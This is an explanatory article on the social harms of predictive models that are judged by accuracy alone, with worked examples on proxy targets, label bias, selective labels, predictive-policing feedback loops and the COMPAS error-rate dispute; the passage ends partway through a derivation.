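# Social harms of predictive models that optimise narrow performance metrics

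## What predictive models optimise and the argument against relying on it

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that estimates an unknown or future outcome from recorded facts. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to find patients who may develop sepsis, and online platforms to predict which post a user will click. Liu, Raji and colleagues report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that over 60 per cent of the United States population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools in its criminal courts.

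Developers usually build predictive models, and institutions usually choose them, to score well on a single measure of how closely predictions match outcomes in past data. Critics argue that this measure leaves out too much: whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters, who bears the errors, whether the resulting decision does any good, and what the people affected can do or say about it. Liu and colleagues, more than thirty researchers from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences, write that developers benchmark most deployed systems for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for the outcomes.

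### From past cases to a decision

A lender might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record holds *features*, the facts the lender knew when the borrower applied: income, existing debts, and years in the current job. It also holds the *target*, the recorded outcome that the developer wants the model to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted within two years. The target is a *proxy* for the *construct*, the thing the lender cares about, perhaps creditworthiness. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an unmeasured one.

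The developer sets aside 1,000 of the loans as test data and trains the model on the other 9,000. Training adjusts the weight of each feature to minimise a *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. Under squared loss, an estimated default risk of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 (0.2²) if the borrower repaid and 0.64 (0.8²) if the borrower defaulted. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the standard result that the score with the lowest average squared loss across a population is the share of people with the same features who have the outcome. A score of 0.2 is therefore an estimate about a group. It means that about one in five borrowers with the same income, debts and job history defaulted, but it doesn't distinguish those who defaulted from those who repaid.

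The developer then runs the finished model on the 1,000 loans not used in training, to check that it does more than reproduce its training data. To turn the model's scores into decisions, the lender sets a *threshold* and refuses everyone whose score reaches it. The best threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a default costs the lender L and turning away a good customer costs C. For an applicant with default risk p, lending costs pL on average and refusing costs (1 − p)C, so refusal is cheaper whenever p exceeds C/(C + L). The threshold is therefore 50 per cent when the two costs are equal, and 10 per cent when a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer.

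Doctors reason in the same way. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10 per cent, and using it means accepting that up to nine women with benign tumours will have this surgery for every woman with cancer who has it.

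### Counting the errors

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 test loans ended in default, a *base rate* of 5 per cent, and that the model, with its 10 per cent threshold, sorts all 1,000 as shown in the table below, called a confusion matrix.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that were correct, here (30 + 855)/1,000, or 88.5 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 95/950, or 10 per cent. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, here 95/125, or 76 per cent. The last two rates count the same 95 borrowers against different totals. The lender can therefore truthfully say that the model flags only one good borrower in ten, even though,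 as a refused applicant could point out, about three in four flagged borrowers repaid.

A model that flags nobody is wrong about the 50 defaulters and right about everyone else, so its accuracy is 95 per cent, well above the other model's 88.5. (Google's course for developers gives the same example with a base rate of 1 per cent, where a useless model scores 99.) Yet the model that flags nobody costs the lender more. Its 50 missed defaults, at nine units each, come to 450, while the other model's 20 missed defaults and 95 lost customers come to 275.

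Accuracy ranks the two models the wrong way round because it counts every error equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that, in general, choosing a model by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating a wrongful release as exactly as bad as a wrongful imprisonment. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no predictions at ICML, a large general conference on machine learning, and at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of such systems. More than half of the relevant papers at each conference used it. The review covered only research papers, and vendors may use different metrics.

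Many developers instead report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. The test loans contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 means the model ranks the defaulter higher in 38,000 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does giving everyone the same score, as the model that flags nobody does. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives 0.7 to 0.8 as the typical range for deployed models.

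AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from the tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although doctors who followed the new figures would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery. A check of *calibration* would reveal the error, because about 20 per cent of people given a risk of 20 per cent should have the outcome. But a model can be calibrated and still fail to distinguish between people. If 5 per cent of applicants for a loan default, a lender who gives every applicant a risk of 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any of them apart. Accuracy, AUC and calibration over the whole test set all measure *aggregate performance*, which is averaged over everyone in the data.

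### Predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the criticism. It is directed at "predictive optimization", a term the paper coined for systems that meet three criteria: they use machine learning, they predict a future outcome, and their predictions are used to make decisions about individuals. Four hypothetical ways for a college to choose its students show which systems the term covers.

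| Admissions algorithm | Machine learning? | Future outcome? | Decides about individuals? | Predictive optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit applicants above a set test score who have at least one extracurricular activity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Imitate the past decisions of admissions officers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rank high schools by predicted college performance and admit from certain schools | Yes | Yes | No | No |
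| Predict each applicant's grade average after the first year and admit the highest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that imitates admissions officers adopts whatever they weighed, including their prejudices. If the model predicts grades instead, the data alone determine how much each criterion counts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how people therefore argue largely about the choice of target under predictive optimization, whereas in ordinary policy-making they argue about which criteria matter and how much. Predictive optimization is attractive because its goal is explicit and anyone can measure success against it. Advocates add that models predict better than people do.

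Excluding high school rankings is the least convincing exclusion, since a pupil at a low-ranked school loses a place just as surely as a pupil with a low personal score. The same criterion excludes software that tells police which areas to patrol. Wang and colleagues accept that some cases are borderline, such as when a judge treats a risk score as one factor among several, and argue that their critique applies more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, meets all three criteria. So does a travel agency that predicts who will soon want a holiday and sends those people advertisements. By the same reading, a feed that picks posts for each user by predicted clicks also meets them. Meeting the definition therefore does not by itself count against a system.

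Wang and colleagues illustrate these harms with an invented US state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must pass a driving test and a risk evaluation, which uses a model of how drivers' attributes relate to accidents. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 per cent more licensed teenagers. Accidents fall at first, but the gain in safety is much smaller than forecast. Because accidents are rare, the developers had used speeding violations as a proxy for risk, and their data contained no drivers under 16. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so refusals follow racial and economic lines, and some families move to richer districts to improve a child's chances. Parents cannot plan when to buy a car because nobody knows when a child will qualify. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who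 fail are bullied, and they cannot appeal effectively because they are not told why they were refused.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence, but it shows how many separate things can go wrong that the state could not have foreseen from the model's accuracy on past drivers.

For evidence Wang and colleagues turned to real systems. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times* and the descriptions of data-science contests with prizes above $50,000, and found 47 applications that might fit the definition. From these they picked eight that were still in use, well documented and especially consequential. The eight predict pre-trial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool), job performance (HireVue), school dropout (EAB Navigate), creditworthiness (Upstart), suicide risk (Facebook),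 medical risk (Optum's ImpactPro) and life insurance risk (Velogica). Meanwhile the team read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such tools, as two of its members recount in *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, and drew seven flaws from them:

- good predictions may not lead to good decisions;
- the target differs from the construct;
- the data a model learned from differ from the setting where it is used (*distribution shift*);
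- social outcomes resist accurate prediction;
- performance differs between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can cure;
- people cannot properly contest the result;
- people change their behaviour to suit the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Wang and colleagues found that all seven flaws applied to all eight systems, but they class the evidence for 34 of these 56 findings as partial or circumstantial, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They attribute this to secretive vendors and a lack of published research. That is plausible, but it leaves the pattern less firmly established than a full table suggests. They also chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random, so the study can show that the flaws recur in important systems, but it doesn't estimate how common they are among predictive models in general.

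### The argument

Put in order, the case against relying on predictive accuracy has five premises.

1. **The target is a proxy.** Developers train on what the records contain, such as an arrest, because nobody has a full record of what the institution cares about, such as a crime. A model may predict the record well and the construct badly.

2. **An average does not show who bears the errors.** An accuracy of 88.5 per cent is the same figure whether the 95 wrongly flagged borrowers live all over the city or in one district. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) makes a related point about the psychologist Paul Meehl's well-known case for formulas over expert judgment: "better", there, means better on average.

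3. **An accurate prediction does not settle which action helps.** A student may be very likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, Wang and colleagues observe, and an intervention meant to prevent dropout will do little for that student. The standard mathematics is no guide here. As *Classification* notes, it assumes that nothing done on the basis of the features can influence the outcome, and a college that offers help to students at risk is trying to influence exactly that.

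4. **Accuracy is a measurement made in one setting.** Test data usually come from the same source as the training data. The lender in the example knows how the model performs on its own past loans, and has measured nothing about another region or a recession.

5. **An accuracy score contains nothing about people's choices, reasons or objections.** Applicants may adapt to the model, ask for a reason, dispute an entry in their file, or deny that anyone should make the decision in this way at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the use of COMPAS would be just if it showed no racial disparity. Someone who answers no may be objecting to detention for crimes not yet committed, and that objection concerns what the state owes every defendant.

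Six of the seven flaws fall under these premises, with contestation and Goodhart's law both under premise 5. The exception is the difficulty of predicting social outcomes, which is a reason to doubt that the models are accurate, while the five premises are meant to hold even when the models are accurate. It still strengthens premise 2, since a less accurate model makes more errors that somebody has to bear.

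Writers on the subject draw two conclusions and do not always distinguish them. The weak conclusion is that accuracy is not sufficient grounds for deploying a model. Any one of the premises is enough to establish it in a given case, because each describes a way an accurate model can lead to a bad or unjustified decision. Many people who build predictive models already accept this conclusion. The tumour model has an AUC of 0.91, but Van Calster and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude that a model is fit to aid decisions about surgery because it has good discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) and good calibration. They propose adding a measure that weighs the harm of each kind of error, rather than giving up the models.

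The strong conclusion, which Wang and colleagues state on their project page, is that any application of predictive optimization is "illegitimate by default" unless its developer explains how it avoids the seven flaws. This conclusion needs premises beyond the five. The flaws must arise from the modelling process itself, so that future systems can be expected to have them too, and redesign must be unable to remove them without also removing what made the system cheap and attractive. The argument also assumes that a system with power over people's prospects must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, and that developers bear the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification where the state decides, where people have no alternative provider, where the consequences are severe, and where the system imposes a burden such as detention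 rather than providing an opportunity.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues have softened their wording. In the abstract of the 2023 draft, they wrote that their concerns render predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they write that these concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", though they still put the burden of evidence on developers. The textbook, which shares two authors with the paper, makes no blanket claim about legitimacy. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives credit card fraud detection as a case where legitimacy is hardly in question, because US law caps a customer's liability at $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of mistakes. One can therefore accept the weak conclusion for all uses and the strong one only for some. How many uses the strong one covers depends on how regularly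 the five premises hold in real systems, and on whether the rules or officials that a model would replace do any better.

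## The recorded target and the thing that matters

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, want to know which children face maltreatment. Their files don't record maltreatment directly, so the developers of the county's screening tool trained it to predict two things the files do record: placement in foster care and repeated referrals of a family, both within two years. A neglected child counts as safe in these data if nobody reports the neglect, and a family may count as dangerous because a hostile neighbour repeatedly reports it. The first premise of the argument against relying on accuracy is about this gap between what the tool predicts and what staff want to know.

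Wang and colleagues list the construct and the target for each of their eight systems. The table gives four of these systems, each with a case in which the target doesn't match the construct.

| System | Construct | Target | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | A defendant reoffends and the police never find out |
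| EAB Navigate | School dropout | At some colleges, enrolment until the next autumn | A student transfers to another college |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | A reliable borrower takes a low-paid job |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | A sick patient cannot get to a doctor |

Online platforms make a similar substitution when they predict clicks in place of what users prefer.

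### How a mismatch differs from other faults in the data

Suppose a lender's clerks record the wrong outcome for one loan in ten, at random. Borrowers with a true default risk of 5 per cent will have a recorded default rate of 14 per cent, and borrowers with a true risk of 20 per cent will have a recorded rate of 26 per cent. Both recorded rates are too high, but the riskier group still ranks higher, so a lender who refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants refuses the same people as it would with correct records.

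Now suppose the clerks make mistakes at only one branch, where they miss half of all defaults. Borrowers there with a true risk of 20 per cent appear to have a risk of 10 per cent, so the model ranks them as less risky than some safer borrowers from other branches. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this kind of systematic error *label bias*, where "label" means the recorded target. More data will not correct it, because a million more loans from the same branch would still show a risk of 10 per cent for these borrowers.

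A mismatch between a model's target and the construct it stands for is a different fault from an unrepresentative sample. A lender with records only of city borrowers may misjudge farmers even if every recorded outcome is correct, and adding farmers' loans would help. A mismatch between target and construct can persist even when the records cover everybody.

Let Y be the construct, Y′ the target and X the features. Training produces an estimate of E[Y′ | X], the average target among people with features X, but decision-makers need E[Y | X]. The difference between these averages is most harmful when it varies between kinds of people. Accuracy tests cannot detect this difference because they compare predictions with Y′.

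### Cost in place of need

Researchers have documented the problem most fully for ImpactPro, a model sold by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals buy it to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

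Outsiders who audit a commercial model can rarely look inside it, but this team had its inputs and target, as well as the patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare each score with both the patient's later costs and how ill the patient was.

The model was calibrated across Black and White patients for cost but not for illness. Black patients in the top 5 per cent of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

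The two results are consistent because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost more than White patients on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also much sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less, even though all the patients had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but the data cannot show how much each contributed. A more accurate cost model would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the difference in spending more exactly.

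To gauge the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No model achieved the second figure, and the simulation relied on patients' health during the year being predicted, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

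Changing the target, which was tested in a separate experiment, had a smaller effect. Using the hospital's data, the team trained three new models that differed only in their targets, then examined the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
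| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, and none did badly on the others. A hospital comparing the models on predictive performance would have had little reason to notice that the choice of target could nearly double the Black share.

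The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

UnitedHealth publicly defended the model after New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). This is true, but critics object to the model because it was designed to predict cost.

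A better defence of cost as a target is that insurers record every bill, whereas nobody has a single precise measure of health. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used models by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and public agencies built similar models. The care programmes that used these models also existed partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall, and work mainly by preventing the crises that put patients in hospital.

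Healthcare Finance News reported that Optum also called the researchers' conclusions misleading, arguing that the cost model was only one of many data elements meant for selecting patients. At this hospital, the other elements did little to change the proportion of Black patients enrolled. Doctors could consider a patient's full record before enrolling anyone, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

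### Arrest in place of offending

Courts have a harder measurement problem than hospitals, because a blood test can reveal an illness that never produced a bill, while an undetected crime may leave no record. Risk assessment tools therefore predict rearrest. Ample evidence shows that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by going out to look. Many researchers who validate the tools have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, which they regard as a more accurate record of offending.

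*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared arrest rates for Black and White offenders in about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested 56 per cent of the White offenders and 42 per cent of the Black offenders. The gap was wide for robbery (36 against 19 per cent) and narrow for rape (27 against 25 per cent). Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

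Arrest records may thus overstate Black people's share of drug offending and understate their share of robbery. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders: police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records contain too little information about either explanation to decide between them.

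A defendant's location alone could determine whether a judge detains them. Simple assaults led to an arrest 82 per cent of the time in Vermont and less than 35 per cent of the time in Arkansas. Suppose two people, one in each state, each have a 30 per cent chance of committing one such assault that comes to police attention. The rearrest risk is about 25 per cent for the person in Vermont and below 11 per cent for the person in Arkansas. A judge who detained everyone above 20 per cent would jail the first and release the second, although they are equally dangerous.

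Under these conditions, giving a model more information can make it worse. Imagine two men of the same age with three arrests each, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to collect three arrests there, so he has probably offended less. A model that knows his address correctly predicts more arrests for him, and a judge who reads the score as a measure of danger will be misled. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Among people who are alike in their other features, if a further feature is correlated with the target in one direction and with the construct in the other, leaving it out improves predictions of the construct. (The proof covers squared error and models that are linear in that feature.)

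They illustrated the result with 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, but had to simulate who really reoffended, so the exercise shows when the problem would arise but not that it does. Their health care example is stronger evidence because the data included a measure of patients' health. Using an artificial dataset that mimics the hospital's records, they trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The model with more features identified fewer of the patients who would have three or more chronic diseases the next year.

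### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes the records contain.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives come to court and detains the other 40. Six of the 60 fail to return, so a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk at 10 per cent. The true figure for all 100 is between 6 per cent, if none of the detained would have failed to return, and 46 per cent, if all of them would have. The files can't be used to narrow this range because they don't record whether a defendant's relatives came to court.

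Many methods for dealing with the gap assume that past decisions depended only on information in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) drops that assumption and calculates a range for a model's performance instead of a single figure. The range narrows as the analyst assumes more about how the detained resemble the released.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a complete file may not be enough either. The usual correction gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones, but this fails if judges detain everyone accused of a certain offence, because no comparable defendants were released. The paper proposes filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right,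 but if they share a prejudice, the model learns their biased judgements as if they were facts.

Medical records can completely hide the gap between recorded diagnoses and actual illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets that count untested patients as free of the disease. A model trained on such data may underestimate illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

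### Patrols that produce their own data

Police records have a similar defect, since officers make few arrests on streets they do not patrol. If a department uses those records to plan its patrols, a small error in them can grow.

Two hypothetical districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. By chance, police have recorded 11 arrests in North and 10 in South. The police department has one patrol, which it sends each day to the district with more recorded arrests, and the patrol makes one arrest a day wherever it goes. After one day the count is 12 to 10, and after 100 days it is 111 to 10, with 92 per cent of recorded arrests in North. Every morning, the department correctly predicts that North will have more arrests that day than South.

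*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a gentler rule, under which the patrol chooses a district at random in proportion to past arrests. The paper models this as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each draw picks the district to patrol, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. When the districts have equal crime, North's share of patrols eventually settles at a level determined by chance, so even a long record of patrols doesn't show that the districts are the same. With starting counts of 11 for North and 10 for the other district, North's final share averages 52 per cent, but in about one run in three it falls outside the range of 42 to 63 per cent.

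The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If patrols find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second district ends up with virtually all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the second district 52 per cent. A police chief might prefer to concentrate officers where crime is highest, but would still be wrong to think the other district had almost no crime.

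Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. The team compared two Oakland districts, one of which should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols based on estimated drug use. When the urn model counted only crimes that officers discovered, that district received every patrol. When residents' reports had equal weight, its share was about 60 per cent by the team's formula. That figure assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. Drug use also seldom has a victim who would call the police. The loop therefore runs away only when a department relies mostly on crimes its own officers find.

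The paper also offers a correction. If 90 per cent of patrols go to North, the department should discard 90 per cent of the incidents officers discover there before updating the model. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, this kept the predictions close to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail where discovered and reported crime do not follow actual crime.

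These older results come from mathematics and simulation. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had run PredPol on Oakland's drug crime records and compared its predictions with survey-based estimates of drug use. They found that it would repeatedly send officers to the same neighbourhoods. Neither team observed the loop in a real police force. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took on some of its staff and patents. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited predictions, based solely on profiling, that a person will commit a crime, but forecasts about places remain legal there.

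### When people respond to the measure

The people a model scores can also change the records. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the story of a British colonial government whose bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes.

Wang and colleagues' more serious example is LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a score proposed for allocating donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Younger patients tend to live longer, so someone whose kidneys failed at 40 would rank higher than if they had lasted until 55. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score would discourage patients from looking after their kidneys. This is doubtful, because few people would risk years of dialysis to move up a queue. The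 design is still at fault, because it gives an advantage to patients whose kidneys fail early, which doctors try to prevent. Data on past transplants could not have shown how patients would respond to the score, because it was not in use when those patients were treated.

People are more likely to game a model when doing so takes little effort. A job applicant can copy phrases from an advertisement into a CV in a minute, while acquiring the skills may take years. If a hiring model rewards those phrases, they will soon predict who has the skills less accurately than they did in the training data.

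### Choosing a better target

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their work with the manufacturer that label bias can be fixed, and the 84 per cent reduction supports this. Adebamowo and colleagues cite another success, in which researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported. Its measure of severity accounted for much more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did. In both cases someone had already recorded a quantity closer to the construct, and few people disputed that it mattered. Adjusting the old cost predictions for fairness would not have had the same effect, because the model would still have been predicting cost.

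The new targets are proxies too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably misses more illness among people who get less care. A clinic that wanted more of its patients enrolled could also record more diagnoses.

Using several targets makes a decision less dependent on the flaws of any one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out how accuracy trades off against fairness when each is measured on a different outcome, such as the cost of care and the number of chronic illnesses. But someone still has to decide how much each outcome should count, and patient records can't settle that. Combining targets also doesn't help when they share a flaw. Arrests, charges and convictions nearly always begin with a crime the police know about, so an index of all three still misses undetected offences.

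Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the construct in a smaller group and checking the model there if the construct is observable but expensive to measure. If it is not observable, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. Offending is largely unobservable. Researchers can estimate how much crime occurs by surveying victims, but they cannot use those surveys to establish whether a particular defendant committed an unsolved offence. A developer can test how much a model's apparent merits depend on an assumption about hidden crime, and validity tests may rule out some assumptions, but the developer cannot tell from the data which of the remaining assumptions is true.

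People would disagree about some constructs even with complete records. Two managers who had watched the same employee for ten years might disagree about whether the person was good at the job, because one values sales and the other values helping colleagues. A hiring model needs a single target, and whoever chooses it decides whose view applies to every applicant.

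## Unequal errors and the limits of fairness metrics

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that Microsoft sold in 2017 to classify photographed faces as male or female. The software was right for 93.7 per cent of the 1,270 faces, which belonged to members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. The second premise of the argument against relying on accuracy concerns cases like this, in which an average hides which groups the errors affect most.

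Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the United States standards agency, published its first study of how the results differ between groups, and found that accuracy varied widely by age, sex, and race or country of birth. The agency now keeps a running table of these differences, *FRTE Demographics*. The leading algorithms had changed by September 2026 but the disparities persisted, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

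Some gaps in error rates between groups are very large. British police run about 25,000 searches a month in which software compares an image, perhaps from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. A National Physical Laboratory test, made public in December 2025, measured how often a search wrongly returned a match for someone who was not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. These rates apply to a lower setting of the software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If nine in ten searches were for white people and the rest for Black people, the average would be about 0.6 per cent, which is 15 times the rate for white people and about a ninth of the rate for Black people.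 The 5.5 per cent is also an average, of 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women.

Publishing error rates for each group is harder than it seems, because someone has to choose which error rate to compare. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias in face recognition. Courts had faced the same problem ten years earlier.

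### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels those above 4 medium or high risk. ProPublica counted defendants with these scores as flagged, then checked which defendants had a new arrest within two years. The table is calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

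| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. Outside researchers added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova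 (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sets of findings from the same data.

Both sides had good reasons for their choice of measure. A judge who reads a score of 7 needs it to mean the same for every defendant. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise the judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has most to fear from a wrongful flag. Chouldechova calculates how unequal false positive rates could affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants a longer term. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the extra term multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, Black defendants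 who would not reoffend serve 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

Critics found fault with the newsroom's method, but their corrections do not remove the gap in error rates. Some thought 4 was too low a threshold, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at 7. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), found one even among people with few previous offences who faced only a misdemeanour charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious mistake. The newsroom had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year cut-off should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The table's base rates are therefore too high and its false discovery rates too low, but the mistake has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

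### Why the measures conflict

Simple arithmetic ties these rates together. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. Let TPR, the *true positive rate*, be the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and let FPR and FDR be the false positive and false discovery rates. The model then flags

- N × p × TPR people rightly, and
- N × (1 − p) × FPR people wrongly.

Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of rightly flagged people gives a ratio that the false discovery rate also determines. If 40 per cent of flags are wrong, for example, there are 40 wrongly flagged people for every 60 rightly flagged. In general the ratio is FDR/(1 − FDR), so

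(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = FDR/(1 − FDR),

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

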